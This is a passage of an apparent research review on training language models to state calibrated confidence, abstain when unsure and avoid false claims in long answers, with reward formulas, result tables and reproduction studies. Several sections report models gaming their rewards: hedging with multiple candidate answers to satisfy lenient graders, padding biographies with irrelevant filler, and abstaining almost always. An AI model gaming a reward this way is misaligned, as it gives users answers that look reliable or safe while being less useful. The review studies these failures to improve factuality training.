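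The gap alone is weak evidence, because if a model withholds every answer below some confidence level, its confidence will predict whether it answers very well, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder predicted whether the model answered (a median of 64%, where 50% is chance) but not whether the answer was correct (49%).

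The result depends on how well the option probabilities capture the model's evidence for its answer. They are less suitable for reasoning models, where stated confidence was better at identifying correct answers in four of seven comparisons. The experiment shows that stated confidence reflects something other than accuracy, but this could simply be sincere belief. A model that firmly held a false belief would state high confidence in its answer and commit to it, even though the answer was wrong.

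Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activations. Immediately after the model answered, and before it saw the choice to commit or abstain, a simple classifier could predict its decision from these activations with a score of 94% on the same measure. The score for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 66%. Shifting the activations toward low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, even after everything this direction shared with the option probabilities was removed. The internal state behind the model's stated confidence therefore affects whether it abstains.

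Kumaran used ordinary released models and did not train any of them on a confidence reward. Such training can tie reported confidence more closely to correctness. In the BigMath experiments of Tan and colleagues, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 53% after training with the binary reward and 82% after RLCR. Nobody in these studies repeated the test of commitment on a model trained this way, so it isn't known whether the extra component disappears or merely matters less. The question is important for any system that withholds answers when reported confidence falls below a cut-off, as Che and colleagues propose, particularly on topics outside its training data.

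### Faithful to the model or to the facts

A model's stated confidence can match its own uncertainty without matching its accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong birthday in every sample and states 100% confidence, that confidence matches the model's own certainty but is useless to a reader. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, distinguish faithful calibration, where stated confidence matches the model's own uncertainty, from factual calibration, where it matches the model's accuracy. They estimate this uncertainty from how consistent the model's sampled responses are.

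Their method uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The reward combines faithfulness with correctness, factual calibration and correct formatting. The model also predicts how faithful its own confidence scores are, as a share $F_{\text{pred}}$ between 0 and 1, and the trainer compares this with the measured share $F$:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F)^2$$

If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by $1+Z$, where $Z$ is higher when the model predicts its own faithfulness more accurately. For example, when 80% of a response's confidence scores are faithful, that part of the signal doubles if the model predicts 80%, and is still multiplied by 1.75 if the model predicts only 30%. Every faithful response therefore gets a large boost, and accurate self-assessment makes only a modest difference within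 a group.

Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning across ten tasks, with no loss of accuracy. The largest figure is a poor guide to the typical gain. Rewarding faithfulness alone would also be risky, because a model can learn to repeat one answer, right or wrong, and then truthfully report that it is consistent. The rewards for correctness and factual calibration discourage this.

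### Hedged words and lenient graders

Readers usually see confidence expressed in words rather than percentages, but a scoring rule needs a number, and "I think" doesn't correspond to a fixed one. Liu and colleagues therefore first train the model to give its confidence as a number, then have another language model turn that number into suitable hedges. They avoid training the hedges directly because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrases, and the usual measures of faithfulness don't penalise repetition. Human judges preferred the rewritten responses to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. This is evidence that the wording improved, but it doesn't show that readers became better at deciding which answers to trust.

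Verbal labels aren't necessarily more informative than numbers. Kumaran tested a scale of ten labelled levels and one from 0 to 100. In the models that answered without reasoning first, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 53–65% of the time with the labels and 51–68% with the numbers. The labels did help in one case. Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 for over 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but its choice of label still varied.

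Hedging inside the answer is a bigger problem for the reward, because the grader may mark a hedged answer correct. Suppose a model gives 3 July and 15 June each a 30% chance of being someone's birthday. Under RLCR, naming one date with 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average. If the grader accepts any response that contains the right date, answering "3 July or 15 June" with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. The stated confidence is accurate and the reward meets all three conditions, but the model has learned to list possibilities instead of choosing one. Gao and colleagues found that training encouraged such ambiguous answers when a language model did all the grading. Preference training has the opposite problem, because raters tend to mark down even justified hedges.

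Tan and colleagues warn that ordinary grading errors also distort confidence. If a grader accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has a 55% chance of being marked correct. The model then earns the most reward by stating 55% confidence, and a calibration test that uses the same grader will not detect the error.

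## What happens in long answers, where only some claims are false?

The rewards described so far apply to each answer as a whole. That works for a single fact such as a birthday, but a biography can contain fifty statements, and the model may be reliable on some and unreliable on others. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, only about 8% of such biographies are free of errors. A single score for correctness would then treat a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented.

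Abstaining from the whole answer is just as crude because, as *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) notes, it leaves the reader with no content. Even a single sentence can be too large a unit to withhold. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897" gives her nationality, profession and date of birth, and a model may be confident about only the first two.

### Splitting an answer into claims

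Researchers grade long answers claim by claim. In *FActScore* (2023), a widely used method, a language model first breaks the answer into atomic facts, which are short claims that each contain one piece of information. A second step checks each claim against a source such as Wikipedia. If the source supports $F$ of the $T$ claims, the answer's precision is $F/T$.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind this score. There must be no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, and the source must not contradict itself. Every claim counts equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. A true claim that is missing from the source counts as unsupported.

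Precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. A one-sentence biography whose only claim is correct has a precision of 100%, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 has a precision of 90%, although most readers would find the longer one far more useful. *FActScore* warned that a model can raise its score by abstaining more or writing fewer facts.

Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being right raises expected precision only if $p$ is above $F/T$. In the 50-claim biography, any claim less than 90% likely to be right lowers the expected score. As the model drops its weaker claims, precision rises, and so does the threshold for the remaining ones. If this continues, only the claim the model is surest of remains. Researchers therefore also report the number of supported claims, often called the level of detail.

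### Preference pairs ranked by precision

The first methods trained models on pairs of answers ranked by precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten short biographies of each person from a small Llama model and scored them with *FActScore*. In each of the 45 possible pairs, the biography with the higher precision became the preferred response for DPO. Automatic scoring made this practical, since professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes per biography.

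They also tried a version that needs no source. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and asks a model 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. The question has to be precise, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also get the answer "basketball", which would make the model look unsure about the cello.

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer for Llama 2 7B.

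| Training | Biographies: correct / wrong | Medical questions: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| DPO, claims scored by model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

With Wikipedia as the source, errors fell and correct facts increased, so training on precision doesn't always shorten answers. The sampled answers were all short paragraphs, which may have left little room to improve precision by writing less. Human evaluators confirmed the improvement for the older Llama 1 model, judging 58% of the facts in its biographies correct before this training and 85% after.

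Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that the source of the preferred answers affects factual precision. They trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of biographies. A version of the model with access to retrieved documents wrote the preferred biography in each pair, and the model itself wrote the rejected one. The preferred biographies were more accurate, yet the trained model's precision fell from 39% to 24%. Training only on pairs of the model's own answers raised precision from 39% to 42%. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training on unfamiliar facts encourages fabrication.

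Lin and colleagues also had to deal with prompts that don't ask for facts. A story about a pig who goes to the moon, for example, should not lose reward for being false. In their method, FLAME, the model first classifies each prompt as fact-seeking or not. For fact-seeking prompts, supervised fine-tuning uses the pretrained model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO uses the usual helpfulness pairs for all prompts and adds pairs ranked by precision for the fact-seeking ones. These are the results for biographies by Llama 2 70B. The win rate is how often an automatic judge preferred each model's answers on general instructions to those of the model in the first row.

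| DPO pairs | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Factuality only | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on factuality pairs alone made the model less helpful, while FLAME kept helpfulness and cut unsupported claims by about a fifth, though more than half of its claims were still unsupported. Leaving out the classifier and building factuality pairs for every prompt raised precision slightly but lowered the win rate to below 50%. The FLAME model wrote a short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, while the model trained only for helpfulness wrote a long one with many errors. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of a famous actor.

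Training on one kind of text may not carry over to others. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), nearly all the preference algorithms tested improved Llama 3 8B's biographies after training on biography pairs, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of questions.

### Paying for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, moved from fixed pairs to GRPO. Checking had been too slow for this, since VeriScore, a method that looks up each claim with a web search, took about two minutes per response. They cut the time to under five seconds by processing claims in parallel. Their reward is

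$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, and the second rewards detail. In the third, $J$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the starting model's, and 0 otherwise.

The third term addresses a failure the team saw in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant.

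The weight on detail, $\lambda$, also changes how sure the model should be before it adds a claim. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding another raises the expected precision term only if the new claim is more than 73% likely to be right. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold for adding a claim falls to 65%.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of the terms. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, and the win rate compares each model with the untrained one.

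| Reward | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

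Precision alone gained 24.7 points, but the judge preferred the untrained model's answers more than half the time. Adding relevance lost 1.6 of those points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. In the second row, the number of supported claims rose instead of falling, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator, which gives a single correct claim a score of only 0.5, compared with 0.88 for 45 correct claims out of 50.

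The row for precision and a little detail has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model had padded its answers with true but irrelevant general statements. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) also found that this kind of reward rises with the number of such filler claims.

With all three terms and a heavy weight on detail, the model made 88% more supported claims than before training. It made about 15 more supported and 6 more unsupported claims per answer than the model trained on precision and relevance. The extra claims were therefore about as accurate as the rest, and the win rate seems to have dropped more because the answers lost relevance or focus than because of errors.

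DPO on pairs ranked by precision reached nearly the same precision as the main model (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to both online training and the fuller reward. GRPO with precision as the only reward had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two-thirds of the gap comes from the relevance term.

No human checked these results, and the evaluation used the same checking method as the reward, though with different models. Some topics were also harder than the averages suggest. On biographies, the main model's precision rose from 26% to 47%, so just over half of its claims were still unsupported.

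### Brevity as a way to score

An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more strongly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer 1 if the grader could verify every claim and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 for thin content and up to 0.2 for formatting faults. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, one with ten 60% of the time and one with fifty 8% of the time. Avoiding the full 0.2 penalty for thin content would just outweigh the added risk of an error in going from five claims to ten, but not in going from five to fifty.

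The trained models wrote less. The table gives averages per answer for Qwen3-4B. The last two columns are calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy.

| Test | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (open questions) | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied text) | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

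On biographies the change clearly helped, because most of the original claims were false. On the other two tests, the model was already mostly right, and it lost about three supported claims for each unsupported one it avoided.

The share of FActScore answers without any error rose from 5% to 44%. However, the test counts an answer with no claims as fully correct, and the trained Qwen models abstained on about 30% of these questions, so abstentions probably account for most of the rise. The training data had rewarded "I don't know" only on short questions, but the models also learned to say it when asked for long answers.

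Wang and colleagues compared three ways to discourage thin answers:

- A language model scores how much relevant information the answer contains. This is the penalty in the main reward, and answers stayed accurate but short.
- A judge compares the answer with the untrained model's answer and rewards it if it is more informative. This also failed to add many claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many fabrications, even though it was supposed to ignore accuracy.
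- The reward includes the number of claims divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

The claim-count ratio rewards false claims as well as true ones. Chen and colleagues' detail term avoids this fault because it counts only supported claims. When Wang and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims, the results changed little apart from slightly higher accuracy per claim.

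Rewards based only on coverage have the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain. They added a term that requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct. Answers became much shorter but covered about as many points, and their win rate against the starting model on a set of medical questions rose from 11% to 68%.

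### Rewarding a model for what it already knows

Measuring recall requires a list of the facts a good answer should contain, but most questions have no such list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the model's own answers. Its method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each training question from the starting model, extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, form a checklist of what the model knows and can express.

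During training, one reward measures how many checklist items the new answer states correctly, and another measures the share of the items it addresses that are right. A small truthfulness model, trained on the verified claims, scores every claim in the answer, including claims outside the checklist. Scoring needs no web search at this stage, so it takes about 2 seconds per response, compared with 11 for *FActScore*.

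Suppose a checklist has 20 facts, and an answer gets 12 right, contradicts 3 and omits 5. Its recall is 60% and its precision on the checklist is 80%. An answer with a single correct fact has a recall of 5% and a precision of 100%. If the truthfulness model gives the longer answer 0.8 and the shorter one 1, and the three rewards are weighted equally, the longer answer scores 0.73 and the shorter one 0.68. With the weights the team preferred (a quarter, a quarter and a half), the longer answer scores 0.75 and the shorter one 0.76. Whether the training discourages very short answers therefore depends on the weights, and on a further reward for general quality.

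The team varied the weights for Qwen2.5-14B. The precision and recall in the table come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, with recall measured against a target of 32 supported claims. The win rates are against the starting model.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 66% | – | – |
| Checklist only | 42% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
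| Checklist and truthfulness | 55% | 68% | 95% | 66% |
| Truthfulness only | 72% | 37% | 37% | 15% |

Training for truthfulness alone nearly halved recall, and on Factory, a set of especially hard questions, the judge almost always preferred the starting model. The combined reward raised precision by 12 points without lowering recall. The starting model had no instruction training, which makes the very high win rates less impressive. When the team applied KLCF to an instruction-tuned version, recall on LongWiki still rose from 55% to 71% and precision from 55% to 58%.

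Li and colleagues acknowledge that KLCF teaches a model to express more of what it knows but can't teach it new facts. They also warn that relying on the model's own knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, so they check the claims against Wikipedia before training.

### Leaving out or flagging single claims

A model can also abstain from part of an answer. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train a model to reason about a question, list the claims it could make and state its confidence in each. To answer a user, the system drops every claim below 80% confidence and writes the answer from the rest, showing its confidence next to each one.

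One example in their prompts is about the strike before Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators gets 40% confidence because sources disagree on the number, while the claim that they killed several gets 95%. The final answer includes only the vaguer claim, so the reader still learns that people died.

The training separates confidence from accuracy. The team samples four responses per question and picks the one whose confidence is least accurate by Brier score. A larger model then corrects the confidence in that response without changing its claims, so the two versions differ only in confidence. DPO trains on the corrected version as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

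GRPO then improves the claims themselves. With $z_k = 1$ for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the reward is

$$\sum_k (z_k - 0.6)$$

When the three-way reward is applied to each claim with a confidence threshold of 60%, a supported claim earns 0.4, an unsupported one loses 0.6 and an omitted one earns nothing. Unlike precision, the threshold doesn't depend on the other claims in the answer. The biography with 45 correct claims out of 50 earns 15 points, and the single correct sentence earns 0.4. These values come from giving 1 point for each supported claim and deducting 0.6 for every claim made. If the deduction were 1, even a correct claim would earn nothing, and Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model too conservative. The reward also favours vagueness, because "several" earns as much as "two" and is more likely to be right.

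The update skips the words and numbers that express confidence, so that this stage doesn't disturb the confidence scores. When the team instead trained accuracy and confidence together, by adding a Brier term to the GRPO reward, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 90%. They say this happened because correct claims came to outnumber wrong ones, so high confidence was usually safe, and because differences in reward between responses depended mostly on which claims were right.

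Their joint reward also has a weakness in how it scores false claims. Each claim earns $z_k + 1 - (z_k - p_k)^2 - 0.6$, where $p_k$ is the stated confidence, so even a false claim with zero confidence earns 0.4. A better-designed joint reward might have done better. The measured difference between separate and joint training was also modest. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to cause hallucinations, separate training gave a true claim higher confidence than a false one 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the best joint version. The share of supported claims was almost the same, at 84.4% and 83.9%.

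With separate training, Llama-3.1-8B reached 66% precision on biographies, compared with 47% for the model of Chen and colleagues. Part of this gain comes from dropping uncertain claims. The comparison is also imperfect because Liu and Wang's model lists its own claims for checking, while VeriScore extracts claims from the other model's text. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) instead lets the user set the confidence level, such as 80% or 90%, by fine-tuning a model on examples that pair a requested level with a suitable biography.

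Leaving out a claim doesn't work when later ones depend on it, as in a mathematical solution. Wu and colleagues, who derived a confidence reward by averaging over thresholds, therefore keep the whole solution and highlight its doubtful steps. The model states a confidence for each step, but training checks only the final answer, so these confidences must be combined into one.

The confidence scores for each step can be combined into one score for the whole solution by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence in every step, multiplying gives a reasonably low 11% for the whole, although each step is still overconfident. Taking the lowest score gives 80%, so the model has to lower its confidence in at least one step to avoid the penalty. On very hard competition problems, a correct step had higher confidence than a wrong one 79% of the time after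 training with the lowest score and 74% with the product, up from 62% before training. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct. A biography has no final answer to check in place of its individual claims, so a developer who wanted a model to flag a doubtful birthday this way would still have to check the claims one by one during training.

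## How much helpfulness is lost, and do the reported gains hold up?

Penalising wrong answers usually reduces the number of correct ones too, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the model answered 56.3% of questions correctly and 43.7% incorrectly with the binary reward, 34.9% and 11.5% with the three-way reward, and 42.7% and 16.7% with KARL.

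Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point to the user, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. Over 100 questions, the binary model earns $56.3 - 43.7L$ points and the KARL model $42.7 - 16.7L$. They tie when

$$L = \frac{56.3 - 42.7}{43.7 - 16.7} \approx 0.50$$

By the same calculation, the three-way model overtakes the binary model at a penalty of 0.66 and KARL at 1.5. The binary model is therefore best for penalties below 0.5, KARL between 0.5 and 1.5, and the three-way model above that. Beyond a penalty of about 3, all three lose points overall, so a model that never answered would do better. KARL is the best choice for the quiz player, whose penalty is 1, but none of the three is worth using for the nurse, whose penalty is 9.

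### Scores that can reward needless abstention

Papers rarely report results at several penalty levels. Most use one or two summary scores, and the choice of score can change which method ranks first.

| Measure | Binary reward | Three-way reward | KARL | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.3% | 34.9% | 42.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 56.3% | 75.2% | 71.9% | undefined |
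| Truthfulness score | 12.6 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Rely score | 56.3 | 59.8 | 66.8 | 0 |

The truthfulness score (accuracy minus the error rate) gives each wrong answer a penalty of 1. Abstaining on questions at random moves this score toward zero, which lowers a positive score and raises a negative one. On MuSiQue, every model that Wei and colleagues compared scored below zero, with or without retrieved documents, so a model that never answered would have scored higher than all of them. Without documents, the best version of Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.7 percentage points. It answered 3.5% of the questions and got fewer than half of those right.

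Gao and colleagues rank methods by the Rely score, which comes from Xu and colleagues. It is a weighted average of accuracy and the share of questions that the model did not get wrong. In the general version, the weight $\alpha$ represents how much users mind errors. If $T$ is the share of correct answers and $U$ the share of abstentions, the score is $T + \alpha U$, so each abstention is worth a fixed fraction of a correct answer. But the version in common use sets $\alpha$ to the model's own coverage, which gives

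$$T + U(1-U)$$

The second term is a bonus for abstaining. It reaches 25 points when the model abstains on half the questions, no matter which ones. If the binary model abstained on a random 22% of the questions, its accuracy would drop from 56.3% to 43.9%, but its Rely score would rise to 61.1, higher than that of the three-way model, which had learned when to abstain.

Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't measure coverage, the share of questions a model attempts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested the published version of KnowRL, a GRPO method that rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after, much as the original paper had reported. But the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, because the model abstained on 93% of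 the questions after training, up from 10%.

Errors also fell, from about 440 to 33, so most users would still prefer the trained model. But the higher score is not evidence that the model knew more, and with only two correct answers, the rise could be due to chance.

### An independent reproduction of five methods

Amatya and colleagues retrained five methods, first as the original papers describe them and then all on the same model. None of the published results reproduced completely. FLAME and the GRPO method of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, both reward claims in long answers. FactAlign trains on whole responses and single sentences labelled as desirable or undesirable. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds this estimate to the prompt and trains with PPO. The fifth method is KnowRL.

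To replicate FLAME, the team retrained Llama 2 70B. Its biographies scored 2.6 points higher on precision than those of a model trained only for helpfulness, compared with 5.6 points higher in the original paper. The claim that the method doesn't reduce helpfulness did not hold up. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, an automatic judge preferred FLAME's answers to the helpfulness-only model's 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The team had to substitute its own reward models for unreleased ones and use a newer judge, so it can't tell how much of the difference comes from the method.

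KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets a confidence threshold of two-thirds for answering. The method begins with a supervised warm-up. Without it, the model abstained on at least 97% of questions by the last fifth of training. With the warm-up and the learning rate given in the paper, it abstained on only 0.2%. With the warm-up and the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times higher, it again abstained on almost every question. The model did not settle at an intermediate abstention rate in any of the five runs.

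The other three results were weaker than published, but for different reasons:

- FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. A smaller model that the team retrained lost 2.6 points, where the original had gained 24.8. The team had left out the general preference data, and the original paper had also found a slight loss without it.
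- FactGRPO raised precision on biographies by 1 point, compared with 21 in the original paper, and the number of supported claims fell. The team trained for only a tenth as many steps, so this result says little about the full method.
- FAITH gained 0.3 points of precision on questions it classed as known, compared with 1.2 in the original version without retrieval. It hardly ever abstained, even though it classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the model.

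For the common test, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method. The precision in the last column is the average share of the claims in a biography that web search results supported.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct / abstained / wrong | TruthfulQA: correct / abstained / wrong | Biographies: supported claims / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% / 81% / 15% | 42% / 11% / 48% | 12.0 / 35% |
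| FLAME | 3% / 85% / 12% | 42% / 11% / 47% | 10.6 / 34% |
| FactAlign | 3% / 81% / 16% | 44% / 11% / 45% | 11.7 / 34% |
| KnowRL | 3% / 82% / 15% | 40% / 12% / 47% | 11.3 / 28% |
| FactGRPO | 5% / 41% / 53% | 23% / 37% / 40% | 10.1 / 34% |
| FAITH | 5% / 0% / 95% | 17% / 3% / 80% | 0.4 / 37% |

No method substantially beat the untrained model. On SimpleQA, FactGRPO more than tripled the error rate and FAITH raised it sixfold, because both made a cautious model start guessing. The team's summary score for short answers is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. Despite the increase in errors, this score ranks FactGRPO first on SimpleQA, ahead of the untrained model. FLAME scores slightly lower than the untrained model, although it cut errors by 3.7 points and lost only 0.2 points of correct answers.

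The common test is strong evidence that published gains are hard to repeat, but weaker evidence that the methods don't work. It used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained only adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and ran each method once, often for less time than in the original work. Before this training, the model already abstained on 81% of SimpleQA questions, which left little room to reduce errors. FLAME was also at a disadvantage because it depends on training a model on its own answers, and here the supervised examples came from a different model, Llama 2 70B. The test did not include TruthRL, RLCR or most other methods for short answers.

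### Filler and one-word answers

The rewards explain some of the poor results. Amatya and colleagues asked a FactGRPO model for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider climate and soil. The factuality part of the reward scored this answer 0.93 out of 1. The team had trained this model without the reward's relevance term, but that term adds at most 0.1, and training again with it gave similar results.

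Such filler claims appeared in 36–46% of biographies from every model that wrote at length. Removing them lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and by 11–15 points on general factual questions. Those figures are probably too high, because two human annotators confirmed only 55% of the automatic judgements that a claim was irrelevant, counting only the claims on which they agreed with each other.

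FAITH's supervised examples were short answers to quiz questions, and after training on them the model's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3. It still had the highest precision on biographies, with about 65% of its few claims supported, compared with about 43% for the untrained model. Averaged over biographies, its precision was only 37%, because a biography with no claims counted as zero.

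The way the team checked claims affected measured precision more than any training method did. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed how the methods ranked. A gain of a few points under one way of checking could therefore disappear under another.

### Does caution carry over to other prompts?

A model may abstain only when the prompt tells it to. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The model had apparently learned nothing about abstaining from the uninstructed half of its training. This may be because it almost never abstained without the instruction, so there was nothing to reinforce.

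Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before the user's message. This is easy, but results from tests whose prompts invite abstention may not apply to products without such an instruction.

Inviting models to abstain can also make them do so needlessly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions on which models chose "Unknown" when it was among the options. With that option removed, they got about 66% of these questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they attributed it to the question rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Their answers were clearly better than chance, but with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, abstaining would still have been the better choice on average.

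Wording can change how often a model abstains, even when no one mentions abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 32 points when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user raised gpt-oss's rate by 41 points. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the user asked the model to confirm a claim and the graders counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention. Even so, an abstention rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to how a model will behave in conversation.

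### Abstaining and saying what is missing

An abstention is less of a loss if it includes a next step for the user, but models seldom offer one on their own. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to questions that didn't specify who or what they referred to. Only 27 (5.7%) pointed out the missing context or stated an assumption before answering, and 52% were wrong.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to identify what information is missing from unanswerable problems. For example, one problem gives an equation for $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$, and a useful response points out that $y$ is undefined. On an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one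 0 and an abstention −1.

The team first trained the model to imitate examples and then trained it with GRPO. The table shows the results of the full training and of runs that left out parts of it.

| Model | Answerable: correct / abstained | Unanswerable: abstained / also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% / 19% | 9% / 1% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 50% / 23% | 59% / 44% |
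| Abstain-R1 | 57% / 20% | 68% / 55% |
| Without the penalty for needless abstention | 46% / 36% | 82% / 64% |
| Without the reward for explanations | 56% / 17% | 65% / 50% |
| Without unanswerable problems | 68% / 1% | 4% / 3% |

When Abstain-R1 abstained on unanswerable problems, it explained what was missing 81% of the time. Most of this skill came from the imitation stage, since without it the model gave correct explanations for only 8.5% of unanswerable problems. The extra reward for explanations added 5 points. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved much of the improvement without any training.

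Liang and colleagues' method preserves performance on answerable questions, as they conclude, but only relative to the untrained model. The same training without unanswerable problems gave 68% correct answers, compared with 57% when they were included, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy on this test by about 11 points.

As in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the reward teaches the model to spot faulty questions but not to abstain on sound ones it can't solve, because abstaining on those earns even less than a wrong answer. A question about someone's birthday, for example, is sound even when the model doesn't know the answer.

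When a model is unsure of the exact answer, a less precise one may be more useful than an abstention. A model that can't give Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday might still know that it is in autumn. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) fine-tunes models to answer at the level of detail they are sure of. One of its tests compares them with a model that always says "I don't know". A correct answer wins, even if it is less precise, a wrong answer loses, and an abstention ties, so wins minus losses equals the truthfulness score. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model won more often than it lost. A Gemma model gave more correct answers than before, but it also made more errors and lost more often than it won.

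### Would users put up with it?

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that people would soon abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Its evidence is an analogy with an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements.

A more direct test supports part of this objection. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were correct and others deliberately false. Depending on the group, the system abstained on none, two or four of the questions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

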